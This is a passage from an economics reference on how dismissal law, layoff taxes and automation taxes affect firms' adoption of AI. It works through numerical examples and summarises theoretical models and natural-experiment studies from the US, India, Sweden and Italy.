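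Waiting can be the better choice even when dismissal would be profitable. Suppose the firm can buy the same system on the same terms at the end of any year in which the worker leaves. If the chance of her leaving is 8% a year, the option to wait is worth about 32,800 today. Dismissing her now is better only if restructuring costs less than about 41,000, or ten months' pay. If it costs a year's pay, the firm would gain 23,700 by dismissing her now, but about 32,800 by waiting. Waiting is more attractive still if AI is getting cheaper. Competition makes it less attractive, because a firm that waits may lose customers to rivals that have already cut their costs.

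Lazear's argument suggests a way around the 31 months. If most of that money would go to the worker, she and the firm can agree on a smaller sum. The firm would offer at most the same 41,000. Suppose she expects to spend six months on a benefit of 60% of her pay and then take a job that pays 20% less. Over five years she would lose about 55,000, so she would refuse. If she expected to find a job as good as her current one after those six months, she would lose only 10,000 and would probably accept. The better the jobs that displaced workers can find, the less a high severance entitlement affects adoption. Delays and procedures are harder to bargain away, especially if the procedures also apply to agreed exits.

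### Effects on machines, risky projects and training

In the example, a firing cost protects a worker who already has the post but encourages the employer to automate a vacant one. An employer who hires a person may later have to pay to dismiss them. With a firing cost of 31 months' pay and an even chance of a dismissal in five years, that expected cost has a present value of about 40,100. Installing AI avoids it, so the gain from automating the vacant post rises from 73,700 to about 113,800. Some AI systems that would be too expensive to be worth buying in a country with no firing costs would therefore pay for themselves in a country that has them.

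This effect may be strongest for low-skilled work. Employers tend to dismiss low-skilled staff more often, so strict rules add more to the cost of employing them. Firms then have more reason to mechanise low-skilled work and less reason to mechanise high-skilled work, because the rules make high-skilled labour relatively cheaper. On this reasoning, strict dismissal law would encourage warehouse robots more than software that drafts contracts. Much of today's AI does office work that takes some education, so an argument developed for machines in general may not imply faster adoption of AI.

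Firing costs also make failed projects more expensive. A firm might have to choose between two projects that each need ten new staff on 50,000 a year. The safe one earns 50,000 for certain. The risky one relies on an untested AI system and has an even chance of earning 1 million or losing 500,000. If it fails, the firm has to dismiss all ten people. Without firing costs, the risky project is worth 250,000 on average. At 7 months' pay per dismissal, it is worth about 104,000, still more than the safe one. At 31 months' pay, it loses about 396,000 on average.

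Saint Paul (1996) argues in *Employment protection, international specialization and innovation* that when countries trade, those with low firing costs invent new goods and produce them first. Production later moves to countries with high firing costs, which specialise in improving existing goods. According to Saint Paul, the effect of higher firing costs on research in a closed economy depends on whether research is riskier than production, but once countries trade, a decline in research becomes much more likely.

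Bartelsman, Gautier and De Wind (2016), in *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, built a model in which firms choose between a safe and a risky technology. In the calibrated model, countries with strict employment protection benefit less from new risky technologies. They also found that high-risk sectors in such countries are smaller and have lower productivity growth. The model fits Europe's slower productivity growth relative to the United States since the mid-1990s, but so do many other explanations.

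How well the argument applies to AI depends on how uncertain AI's returns are, and that uncertainty will change over time. A firm that buys a system its competitors have used for three years runs little risk. Strict dismissal law should therefore delay early adoption more than late adoption, which fits Saint Paul's account of countries that take up products once they are mature. The delay could still do harm if early adopters keep their lead.

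Firing costs can give employers a reason to train the workers they cannot dismiss. In a fully competitive labour market, a firm would never pay to teach skills that are useful elsewhere, because it would have to raise the trained worker's wage by the full gain in her productivity or lose her to a rival. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999) explain in *Beyond Becker* why firms pay anyway. When wages rise more slowly than productivity as a worker learns, the employer keeps part of the gain, so it trains her until further training would cost as much as it adds to profit. Minimum wages, union pay scales and the difficulty of changing jobs can all have this effect on wages. Acemoglu and Pischke note in passing that firing costs can have similar results.

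For example, the insurer from the first section must keep a claims handler who earns 3,000 a month and whose best remaining task is worth 1,800. If retraining lets her do work worth 2,700, the insurer gains the whole 900 a month because her wage stays the same. Without the duty to keep her, it would have dismissed her and had no reason to train her.

*The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (1998), by the same two economists, suggests that the more regulated labour markets of Europe and Japan may produce more employer-paid training than the US market. Country figures in *Beyond Becker* give this some support. About 72% of young workers in Germany received formal training, compared with 24% in France and 10% of Americans in their first seven years of work. But the surveys measured training differently, and these countries differ in many ways besides dismissal law. The gap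 between Germany and France, which both restrict dismissal, suggests that other institutions, such as German apprenticeships, matter a great deal.

A credible promise of continued employment could similarly encourage workers to cooperate when a firm introduces AI. Claims handlers who expect to lose their jobs once the AI works, for example, have little reason to explain how they deal with difficult claims. The benefit depends on how much the system still needs to learn from staff, so it may be large while the firm is setting up the AI and small afterwards.

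### A layoff tax equal to the benefits

The models so far mostly treat a firing tax as harmful, but Blanchard and Tirole (2006) argue in *The joint design of unemployment insurance and employment protection. A first pass* that a layoff tax is beneficial when the state pays unemployment benefits.

In their model, a firm hires a worker and then learns how much she can produce. Being unemployed is worth b to her, before any benefit, so for the economy as a whole she should stay only if her output is above b. But the firm dismisses her whenever her output is less than w + τ − f, where w is her wage, τ the payroll tax and f the layoff tax. Workers dislike risk and firms do not, so the best arrangement also insures her fully, with an unemployment benefit, μ, equal to w − b. The firm then makes the right decision only if f − τ = μ. Since the state also has to balance its budget, the layoff tax must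 equal the benefit and the payroll tax must be zero.

Suppose unemployment is worth 1,200 a month to the claims handler, and a benefit of 1,800 brings her up to her old wage of 3,000. Her best remaining task is worth 1,800, more than the 1,200, so the economy is better off if she stays and does it. With no layoff tax, the insurer dismisses her, because she would cost 3,000 and bring in 1,800. With a layoff tax of 1,800 for each month of benefit, the insurer would lose 1,200 a month by keeping her and 1,800 by dismissing her, so it installs the AI and redeploys her. If her best task were worth only 1,000, the insurer would dismiss her and pay for her benefit, whereas a strict retention mandate would make it keep her.

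When Blanchard and Tirole wrote, European countries mostly did the reverse. They paid for benefits with payroll taxes, which make staff more expensive to keep, and many let judges decide whether a dismissal was economically justified. Blanchard and Tirole would fund at least part of the benefits with a layoff tax and limit the judges' role. They argue that a firm that bears the cost of a layoff can judge better than a court whether it needs the worker. Under their proposal, the Bilbao judge would not have had to establish whether the furnace maker had really automated its drawing.

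Several complications change the right level of the tax:

- Unemployment may hurt in ways that money does not repair. If the claims handler would give up 500 a month to avoid that harm, the net charge for dismissing her should be 2,300 instead of 1,800.
- Some firms cannot pay. The tax then has to be lower than the benefit, and if firms can foresee it they may arrange to have no assets left when they dismiss people. Blanchard and Tirole suggest that the state might require collateral when a firm creates a job.
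- Workers who bargain over pay after being hired can use the tax as leverage, because the employer loses more if talks fail. This also argues for a tax below the benefit.
- The tax falls hardest on weak firms and on workers who are more likely to lose their jobs, whom employers may then avoid hiring. Subsidies for creating jobs can offset this if the state can tell who these firms and workers are. If it cannot, a lower tax is the second-best answer.

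Employers could also harass staff into resigning, or agree with them to report a resignation as a layoff, or a layoff as a resignation. Blanchard and Tirole conclude that nobody can calculate the net effect of these complications. They guess that the harm of unemployment matters a lot, which may justify a layoff tax higher than the unemployment benefit, with lower rates for small firms.

Such a tax would rarely stop AI adoption in cases like the worked example. Six months of benefit at 60% of a 50,000 salary cost 15,000, so a tax of that amount would reduce the firm's gain from 73,700 to 58,700. The tax happens to equal 3.6 months' pay, the level at which Mukoyama and Osotimehin found slower growth. The two results differ because their model has no unemployment benefits, so layoffs impose no such cost on the state. Whether a layoff tax does more good than harm in practice depends partly on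 how much of the cost of benefits employers already pay.

The United States has something close to a layoff tax. Under "experience rating", firms that have laid off more workers in the past pay higher unemployment-insurance taxes. Ratner (2012), in *Unemployment Insurance Experience Rating and Labor Market Dynamics*, modelled the system and predicted that stronger experience rating would reduce both job destruction and job creation. The tax also misses a new insurer that uses AI from the start, because it has no claims handlers to dismiss, whereas a tax on automation itself could reach it.

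### A simulated labour market with AI applicants

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. It has 300 human workers, 25 firms that each start with eight posts, and fixed wages. People have to search for openings, while AI systems see every posting at once and apply to five firms per period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and add posts when they expect the extra sales to cover the cost. They dismiss a person if an AI system could do the job and the savings over 12 periods exceed the firing cost.

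In the main version, AI costs 70% of a human wage, and 12.2 fewer people have jobs than in the same market without AI. Firms dismiss about 22 people in each run, and 94% of them find work again at some point, but they compete for it with AI applicants. Fofanah then raised the firing cost so high that no dismissal was profitable. AI still reduced human employment by 5.0, entirely because it filled openings that would otherwise have gone to people. In this market, a ban on dismissals saves about three-fifths of the jobs otherwise lost to AI.

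Firing costs save no jobs when AI costs as much as a person, because firms then dismiss nobody. Yet 27.7 fewer people have jobs. At this price, AI gives firms less reason to expand than cheap AI does, so fewer new posts go to people, but it still fills vacancies faster than people can. Firms in the model choose the human when both cost the same, so the loss comes from AI's other advantages in the search for jobs. It persists even when each AI system applies to only one firm per period.

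Fofanah writes that the results "put no numbers on real markets", and the simulation shows why. The loss of 12.2 jobs depends on how strongly customers are assumed to respond to lower prices. The loss rose to 21.6 when Fofanah assumed a weaker response and fell to 0.8 with a much stronger one. The confidence intervals around these figures measure only how much the results vary between random runs of the same invented market. Unemployment in that market is about 32% after AI arrives, far above the rate in any rich country today, and wages are fixed, so people cannot compete for jobs by accepting less pay.

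The simulation is also biased toward a dismissal ban because firing costs affect only a firm's decision to replace someone, not its decision to open new posts. The model therefore leaves out the caution in hiring that Bentolila and Bertola described. In a real economy, employers who could never dismiss anyone would probably open fewer posts, and the jobs lost through hiring could exceed 5.0 by an amount this model cannot estimate.

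## Theory: when slowing automation is better than compensating for it

Firing costs slow automation as a by-product of protecting jobs. A government that cares about workers' incomes, rather than the jobs themselves, could let firms automate freely, tax the gains and compensate the people who lose. Under textbook conditions that is the better policy, but several economists have found reasons to slow automation. Most of these reasons arise because real taxes and benefits fall short of the textbook ones, and most of the automation taxes they justify are small and temporary.

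### Produce first, redistribute afterwards

Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government should not tax the goods firms buy from each other, even if its other taxes discourage work or spending. A tax on machines makes firms use more resources than they need to produce the same goods, which leaves less to share out. The government does better to tax what households earn and buy. Firms buy robots and AI systems to produce other things, so the theorem implies an automation tax of zero.

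The theorem requires the government to be able to make lump-sum transfers tailored to each person, or else to tax every good and every kind of labour at its own rate (Costinot and Werning, *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, 2022). It might have to tax a claims handler and a software engineer differently even if they earned the same. Real income taxes depend mostly on how much people earn, not on what work they do.

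Under the related compensation test, a change counts as an improvement if the winners could repay the losers in full and still be better off. In the claims handler example, the insurer gains 2,500 a month by dismissing her. Before any benefits, she loses 3,000 a month for six months and 600 a month after that. The insurer's total gain exceeds her total loss from the eighth month, so dismissal then passes the test when compared with having no AI at all. Compared with redeploying her, it passes only after two years.

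A dismissal passes the test if the winners could compensate the worker, even if she never receives anything. To compensate her fully over the first two years, the state would have to collect 28,800 of the insurer's 60,000 gain, or 48%. At the 25% tax rate in the original example, it would collect 15,000. The test is therefore a good argument for fast adoption if workers are fully compensated, but a weak one if they receive only what governments usually pay.

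### When the tax office cannot see what people do

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) drops the assumption that the government can tax each occupation separately. In its model, robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government sees only what each person earns, so if it pays generous transfers to people on low incomes, well-paid people can claim them too by working fewer hours.

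Suppose a routine worker earns 20 an hour for 40 hours, or 800 a week. An engineer on 50 an hour can earn the same 800 in 16 hours and collect the transfer meant for routine workers, which limits how generous that transfer can be. If a robot tax changes the two wages to 22 and 44, the engineer has to work 20 hours to match the routine worker's 880. Fewer engineers will find that worthwhile, so the government can pay routine workers more. The best tax balances this benefit against the output lost by using fewer robots.

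How long the robot tax should last depends on who can still change occupation. In the model, people choose an occupation before they start work and cannot switch later. The discussion-paper version, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017, last revised 2020), puts the best US tax at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after. The tax then falls to zero because the workers who had already chosen routine jobs have retired. After that, generous support for routine workers would mainly discourage young people from training for other work. For comparison, the effective US tax rate on robots after the 2017 tax reform was 1.8%.

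This argument differs from that of Bill Gates, who proposed a robot tax to replace the tax revenue lost when machines take over jobs. In the model, automation raises total tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace.

The plan also relies on a promise to keep the robot tax at zero in later decades, which would be hard to keep. In each of those decades some people would again be stuck in routine jobs, and the government could help them by taxing robots. AI may also weaken the case for the zero rate itself, which assumes that young people can choose an occupation that machines will not take over. Someone who trained as a programmer in 2018 probably thought she had chosen one. If AI keeps spreading into new occupations, some people will always have trained for the wrong one, and the reason for the tax will keep coming back.

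Costinot and Werning start from the same limit on taxes but make fewer assumptions about how machines and workers interact. Their formula for the best tax depends mainly on how one more robot changes wages at each level of the income distribution. If robots widen the gaps between wages, a tax on robots narrows them, leaving less redistribution to the income tax. Their April 2022 draft used evidence on US industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 and put the best tax at 3.8% to 6.4%. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that the published version has a range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

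The best tax on robots may fall as machines improve, even while inequality rises. In a simple version of Costinot and Werning's model, this happens because each additional robot affects relative wages less once there are many of them, and the remaining effect is spread over more robots. They argue in an earlier working paper that a government with limited tax tools should always welcome better technology, even if it taxes machines a little.

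Taxes of this size would rarely change a firm's decision. A 5% tax on the AI system that cost 40,000 to install would take 2,000 of the employer's 73,700 gain, whereas a restructuring cost of 31 months' pay came to 129,200. The case for a robot tax of a few percent therefore doesn't justify firing costs that high.

The estimates may not apply to AI. They come from a period when the United States had about one industrial robot per thousand workers, and those robots widened wage gaps. If AI mostly lowers the pay of well-paid office staff, it could narrow wage gaps, and the same formula would then imply a subsidy.

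### When displaced workers cannot borrow

In the models of Guerreiro and colleagues and of Costinot and Werning, the government gives up some output to share the rest more equally. Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that slowing automation can make the economy more efficient, so even a government that does not care about equality may have reason to do it.

Their argument is about timing. The claims handler receives 1,800 a month in benefit for six months and then earns 2,400. She would like to borrow during those six months and repay later, but few banks lend to people without a job. An extra 100 now is therefore worth much more to her than 100 plus interest next year. The insurer ignores this when it decides how fast to automate, because it weighs present against future profits at the market interest rate. A tax that delays automation raises incomes in her occupation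 while people in it are short of money, but it lowers output later, when they need the money less.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted a version of the model to the US economy, including its unemployment benefits and income tax. The best automation tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, the economy takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway through the transition to automation. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and new generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain in welfare is 0.20%.

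That is a small gain for a fairly large delay, and its size seems sensitive to how the model is built. Beraja and Zorzi put the gain at 4% in an earlier working paper. They also found there that slowing automation helps when social insurance is generous, but the argument must weaken as benefits rise. If the claims handler's benefit were 2,400 a month, for example, she would have no months of low income in which she needed to borrow.

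Transfers that fully removed the need to borrow would be better than the tax. Beraja and Zorzi study the tax because they doubt that governments can pay such transfers. To do as much through wage supplements for workers whose jobs are automated, the US government would have to pay them an average of about $20,000 each. The total would be far more than it budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Whether a country should slow automation for this reason therefore depends partly on how much its voters are willing to spend on benefits.

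### When layoffs reduce other firms' sales

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a reason for slowing automation that would hold even if the government cared only about profits. Displaced workers spend less, and much of the spending they cut would have gone to firms other than their former employer. A firm that replaces a worker with AI therefore keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the resulting fall in sales.

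Their model has several identical firms, each with a fixed number of posts and a fixed output. The following numbers are the ones they use for illustration, with the wage set at 1:

- AI does a post's work for 0.30, so replacing a person saves s = 0.70.
- A displaced worker recovers 30% of her old wage from a new job or from transfers, so she loses 0.70. Workers spend half of their income on the sector's goods, so the sector loses ℓ = 0.35 in sales for each person displaced.
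- Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Installing AI in a share α of the posts costs (k/2)α² per post, where the friction k is 1.
- There are N = 7 firms. They produce as much as before, so when customers spend less, prices fall and every firm loses the same amount of revenue.

If ᾱ is the average share automated across the seven firms, each firm's profit per post is

π = π₀ + sα − ℓᾱ − (k/2)α²

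where π₀ is its profit before anyone automates. When one firm automates another task, it raises the average by only a seventh as much as its own share. The task saves it 0.70, loses it 0.35/7 = 0.05 in sales and costs α to install. The firm carries on until 0.70 − 0.05 − α = 0, which is at 65% of its posts. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole 0.35 and stop at 0.70 − 0.35 = 35%.

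At 35% automation, each firm earns 0.061 more per post than it did before AI. At 65%, it earns only 0.016 more, and more workers have lost their jobs. Foreseeing this does not help the firms, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. A firm that held back would still suffer from its rivals' layoffs and would also give up its own savings. The problem grows with the number of competitors. A monopolist would stop at 35%, two firms would automate 52.5% each, and a very large number of firms would approach 70%.

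An automation tax of 0.30 per task closes the gap. It charges each firm for the six-sevenths of the lost sales that fall on its rivals, so the firm stops automating where 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.05 − α = 0, at 35%. This tax is far higher than the taxes of a few percent discussed above, since it equals the cost of the AI.

### Why most other policies leave a gap

A basic income goes to everyone, so it adds the same amount to a firm's sales however much the firm automates. It raises π₀ but leaves the firm's chosen automation rate at 65%. It could make matters worse over time if the extra spending attracts new firms, because the gap widens with more competitors. A profit tax does not change the chosen rate either. If the state takes a quarter of the profit, the automation rate that maximizes profit also maximizes the remaining three-quarters.

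Severance, wage insurance and worker equity do change the result, because they affect how much spending disappears when a firm automates. The table applies the paper's formulas to the example.

| Policy | Share firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, basic income or profit tax | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Wage insurance: the state pays each displaced worker 0.20 | 66% | 45% | 21 |
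| Severance: the employer pays each displaced worker 0.20 | 46% | 25% | 21 |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% | 29 |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Four of the seven firms agree to hold back | 50% in those four | 35% | 15 |
| Automation tax of 0.30 per task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

Wage insurance and severance narrow the gap equally but have opposite effects on the speed of adoption. With wage insurance, firms automate slightly more than before, and the gap narrows because automation now does less damage to sales. Severance makes each replacement more expensive, so firms automate much less. The joint optimum falls too, because firms count severance as a cost. A government could cite this model in favour of wage insurance if it wants fast adoption, or in favour of severance paid by firms if it wants slow adoption.

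Worker equity helps because workers spend part of the profits they receive. Lost sales reduce those profits, which reduces spending again, so each firm bears more of the damage it does. The effect is small even if workers receive all the profits. A public equity scheme that paid dividends to households would presumably work similarly. No firm would share its profits voluntarily for this purpose, because only about 7% of what it gave away would return as its own sales.

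An agreement among firms has the same problem, because each member would gain by breaking it. Firms also cannot easily check how much their rivals have automated, whereas a tax authority can demand payroll and procurement records. But a tax in one country might push automation abroad.

### A cap and a ban in the same model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not analyse retention mandates. The results below for a cap and a ban are this reference's own calculations, based on their profit function. The cap limits each firm to automating 35% of its posts, while the ban prohibits replacing any workers. Requiring firms to keep each replaced worker on full pay would have the same effect as the ban, because the model includes no other work for that worker and the AI would cost 0.30 without saving anything.

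| | Share automated | Profit per post, compared with before AI | Workers' income per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | +0.016 | 0.545 |
| Tax of 0.30, returned to firms as a lump sum | 35% | +0.061 | 0.755 |
| Tax of 0.30, kept by the state | 35% | −0.044 | 0.755, before any use of the revenue |
| Cap at 35% | 35% | +0.061 | 0.755 |
| Full ban | 0% | 0 | 1 |

The cap gives the same allocation as the tax but raises no revenue. The tax raises 0.105 per post, enough to pay each displaced worker another 0.30. Real firms also vary in how much they gain from AI, and a tax lets those that gain most automate more than 35%, whereas a uniform cap holds every firm to the same limit. This advantage of the tax doesn't appear in the model because all its firms are identical.

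The ban gives firms the lowest profit of the three outcomes that leave no money with the state. Compared with no policy, though, it lowers profit by only 0.016 and raises workers' income by 0.455. In this model, a ban is the best policy for anyone who thinks a unit of workers' income matters at least half as much as a unit of profit. That would be a strong argument for retention mandates if the model described the economy well.

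### How much the model's assumptions matter

The model holds output fixed, so automation can make goods cheaper but not more plentiful. It also measures welfare in money without adjusting for the lower prices. At 65% automation, customers pay 0.2275 less per post for the same goods, but this counts only as a loss to firms. If it is also counted as a gain to customers, the policies rank in the same order, with workers' income, extra profit and lower prices totalling 0.79 with no policy, 0.94 with the cap and 1 with the ban.

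The ban still comes out best because of two of the illustrative numbers. If the 30% that displaced workers recover comes from new jobs, each worker produces 0.30 in her new job, and the AI that replaces her also costs 0.30. These amounts cancel out, so automation leaves the economy worse off by the cost of installing the AI.

If displaced workers recover 80% of their old wage, firms would automate 69% of posts, and their joint optimum would be 60%. The total would be 1.11 with no policy, 1.12 with a cap at 60% and still 1 with a ban. The ban, previously the best option, is now the worst, and the best cap is hardly better than no policy. The ban falls behind a cap at the joint optimum once workers recover more than about 53% of their old wage, and behind no policy at about 64%. The ranking of policies therefore depends heavily on how much of their wage workers recover, which studies of job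 loss can measure.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas allow that AI might create new tasks and move people into better-paid work. If displaced workers ended up earning more than before, layoffs would increase spending, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. They consider this unlikely because displaced workers have suffered large and lasting losses in the past.

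The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If owners spent half, as workers do with their wages, firms would automate 61% and the gap would narrow only from 30 points to 26. Falling wages would also narrow the gap by making workers cheaper compared with AI, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that wages low enough to stop automation would still leave workers poor. More capable AI would widen the gap, because each firm would also automate to take customers from the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that in this case their measure of welfare understates what consumers gain.

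The effect of adding more sectors to the model is harder to predict. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to get worse, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But owners and AI suppliers also spend money in other industries, which supports jobs that a one-sector model leaves out. A central bank could also respond to a general fall in spending by cutting interest rates.

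Unlike other models, this one predicts that profits should fall while firms in competitive industries lay off large numbers of people. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not reached the scale needed to see this, and they describe their result as a structural vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. US payroll data to June 2026 show no widespread displacement, which is consistent with that description.

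### Redistribution that leaves adoption alone

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) argues that the state can compensate every worker who loses from AI without slowing its adoption. Jackson and Kanik contrast this with earlier work, including Korinek and Stiglitz (2019) and Korinek and Lockwood (2026), that focuses mainly on taxing or regulating the technology.

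In the model, complementary workers, such as machine-learning engineers, can either build AI or work in other sectors. Substitutable workers, such as customer-service staff and routine coders, do tasks that AI can also do. As long as firms use both AI and substitutable workers for the same tasks, the two must cost the same, so these workers' wages fall as the price of AI falls. Complementary workers' wages rise faster than total output because the AI sector competes for them. A third group, which includes nurses and many managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it, and its wages rise in line with output.

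The state taxes complementary workers and pays the money to substitutable ones. Jackson and Kanik consider transfers that either keep substitutable workers at their old wage or share the gains in proportion to each group's earlier earnings. The next table applies their formulas to a simple case in which the two groups are equally large, both start at a wage of 100, and only complementary workers build AI. Productivity is 1 when AI first becomes worth using.

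| AI productivity | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Tax to keep the old wage | Tax to share gains equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

At a productivity of 4, substitutable workers earn 50 less than their old wage. A 25% tax on the complementary wage of 200 covers this shortfall and leaves complementary workers with 150. As productivity grows, the tax rate needed to restore the old wage rises and then falls, because the shortfall can never exceed 100 while the taxed wage keeps growing. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax rate that keeps rising, because the gap between the two wages keeps widening. Whether the tax should eventually go up or down therefore depends on which of these goals the government chooses.

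In a version of the model where a monopolist sells AI, its early profits are too small for a tax on them to cover substitutable workers' losses. In a simulation with the same assumptions as the table, the profits become sufficient only when AI is about six times as productive as when firms first used it. The monopolist also charges more than competing sellers would, which slows adoption and keeps substitutable workers' pre-tax wages higher. But faster adoption under competition, combined with redistribution, can leave every group of workers better off than under monopoly, because there is more output to share.

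In Jackson and Kanik's model, the demand problem in *The AI Layoff Trap* cannot arise, because households spend all they earn and firms sell all they produce. The borrowing problem cannot arise either, because substitutable workers move into other tasks at a lower wage without any time unemployed. The model leaves out the costs of retraining and finding a job.

They also assume that everyone works a fixed number of hours whatever the tax, which removes Guerreiro and colleagues' reason for taxing robots. If complementary workers responded to the 25% tax by working 10% fewer hours, the rate would have to be about 28% to raise the same revenue at the same wages, and the economy would lose the output from those hours.

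## Natural experiments: dismissal law, productivity and employment

In most models of firing costs, strict dismissal rules lower productivity, while employment may go up or down. The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from cases where a legislature or court changed dismissal law for some employers but not others. Most of these reforms made dismissal easier. None was a response to AI, so the studies describe firms and workers whose technology was changing at an ordinary pace.

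### How a reform creates a comparison

In March 2015, Italy made it cheaper for firms with more than 15 employees to dismiss newly hired permanent staff and left the rules for smaller firms unchanged. Suppose, using invented figures, that output per worker in the larger firms rose 4%, from 50,000 euros before the reform to 52,000 after it. Some of that rise may have come from Italy's recovery from a recession. If output per worker in the smaller firms rose 3% over the same years, from 48,000 to 49,440 euros, the estimated effect of the reform is the remaining 1 percentage point. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

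The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the reform. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. The reform must also leave the comparison group unaffected, which is doubtful for employment. If a firm of 20 hires someone away from a firm of 12, one gains a worker and the other loses one, so the method gives a difference of two workers although total employment has not changed. Studies of this kind are therefore better evidence about productivity inside firms than about a country's total employment.

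### When American courts restricted dismissal

From the 1970s to the 1990s, many US state courts made exceptions to the rule that employers can dismiss workers at will. Under the public policy exception, an employer cannot dismiss someone for reasons such as refusing to break the law. The implied contract exception holds employers to promises of job security in documents such as staff handbooks. The good faith exception, in its broadest reading, requires a fair reason for any dismissal.

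*Do Employment Protections Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) compares states that adopted each exception with states that had not. It uses census records on about 3.9 million workplaces a year from 1976 to 1999, and more detailed data on about 5,700 large factories. Only the good faith exception, which 13 states adopted, clearly made firms adjust their workforces less.

| Outcome in manufacturing | Estimated change after a state adopted the good faith exception |
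|---|---|
| Year-to-year swings in employment | 5% to 12% smaller in the sector; 1.5% to 4.5% smaller in the large factories |
| Number of new plants | About 7% lower |
| Investment in the large factories | About 7% higher |
| Office and technical staff in the large factories | About 5% higher |
| Output per worker | 1% to 4% higher |
| Total factor productivity | Lower |
| Total employment | About 8% higher |

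The factories bought more machines and employed more skilled staff, so output per worker rose even though total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, fell. The extra investment fits the argument that firing costs give employers a reason to buy a machine instead of filling a vacancy.

The rise in employment is hard to attribute to the exception, because it began a year before the courts acted and grew too large for a fairly modest legal change to explain. California and Arizona, the two largest states to adopt the exception, were growing unusually fast in the late 1980s, and the rise mostly disappears when California is excluded. Whatever raised employment in those states may also have affected productivity, which was already somewhat low before adoption. Investment had been in a slump too, so part of its rise may have been a recovery. For these reasons,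 Autor and colleagues call their findings "suggestive but tentative".

The reduction in employment swings was largest three years after adoption and had disappeared after six. Autor and colleagues suggest that employers at first feared a sweeping restriction, then learned how little the courts would require. Employers would be less likely to misjudge an explicit ban on dismissals.

### Industries and firms that feel the rules differently

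Another approach compares industries, because dismissal law affects some more than others. A construction firm that hires and lays off workers with every project is affected more than a water company. Using this approach, Bassanini, Nunziata and Venn found in *Job protection legislation and productivity growth in OECD countries* (2009) that strict dismissal rules reduce productivity growth in the industries where the rules are most likely to constrain firms. They found no such effect for rules on temporary contracts.

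The estimates for India are much larger. Indian states can soften federal labour law. *Employment Protection Legislation and Plant-Level Productivity in India*, by Dougherty, Frisancho Robles and Krishna, used plant records from 1998 to 2008 to compare states that had done so with states that had not. In the states with flexible rules, total factor productivity was 14% higher in labour-intensive industries and 11% higher in industries with volatile sales.

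The results for industries that use little labour are hard to reconcile. One shows no important difference between states, while the other shows productivity 11% lower in the states that reformed most. If the first is right, the reforms helped some plants and harmed none. If the second is right, some plants gained while others lost, and the effect on a state's overall productivity could be small. Comparisons between industries generally have this problem because they show which industries gained relative to others, but not whether the total effect was positive or negative.

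Sweden provides a cleaner test of a much smaller change. Swedish employers who make staff redundant normally have to dismiss the most recent hires first. Since 2001, firms with ten or fewer employees have been able to exempt two workers of their choice from that order. Bjuggren's *Employment protection and labor productivity* (2018) found that output per worker rose by 2% to 3% in these firms relative to slightly larger ones. The gain is large for such a limited exemption, but keeping the best recent hire instead of the weakest long-serving worker can make a noticeable difference in a firm of eight people. The result may not carry over to a company of 5,000.

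### Italy's reforms of 2012 and 2015

Economists have studied Italy more closely than any other case because it weakened dismissal protection twice in three years, both times only in firms with more than 15 employees. The first change is known as the Fornero reform, after the labour minister, and the second as the Jobs Act.

| | Before July 2012 | Fornero reform, 2012 | Jobs Act, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
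| Permanent staff covered | All | All | Only those hired from March 2015 |
| Right to return after an unfair dismissal | In most cases | Discriminatory and some disciplinary dismissals | Mainly discriminatory dismissals |
| Compensation without reinstatement | Up to 36 months' pay | 5 to 24 months' pay | 4 months' pay in the first two years, rising to 24 after twelve |
| Hiring incentives | | For some groups, such as women and young people | For nearly all permanent hires, in firms of any size |

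(Italy later raised the amounts in the last column to the present range of 6 to 36 months.)

The best-known estimate of the effect on productivity comes from *Job protection deregulation, productivity and the distribution of income in Italy* (Ciminelli and Franco, 2025), an OECD working paper on the Jobs Act. Over the five years after the reform, total factor productivity in the affected firms was on average 1% higher than if it had kept pace with that of smaller firms. The 1% is a difference in the level of productivity, not in its annual growth rate. The gain in output per worker was slightly larger, partly because firms invested more in capital. In the United States, investment had risen when protection became stricter, so the effect of job protection on investment seems to depend on the setting.

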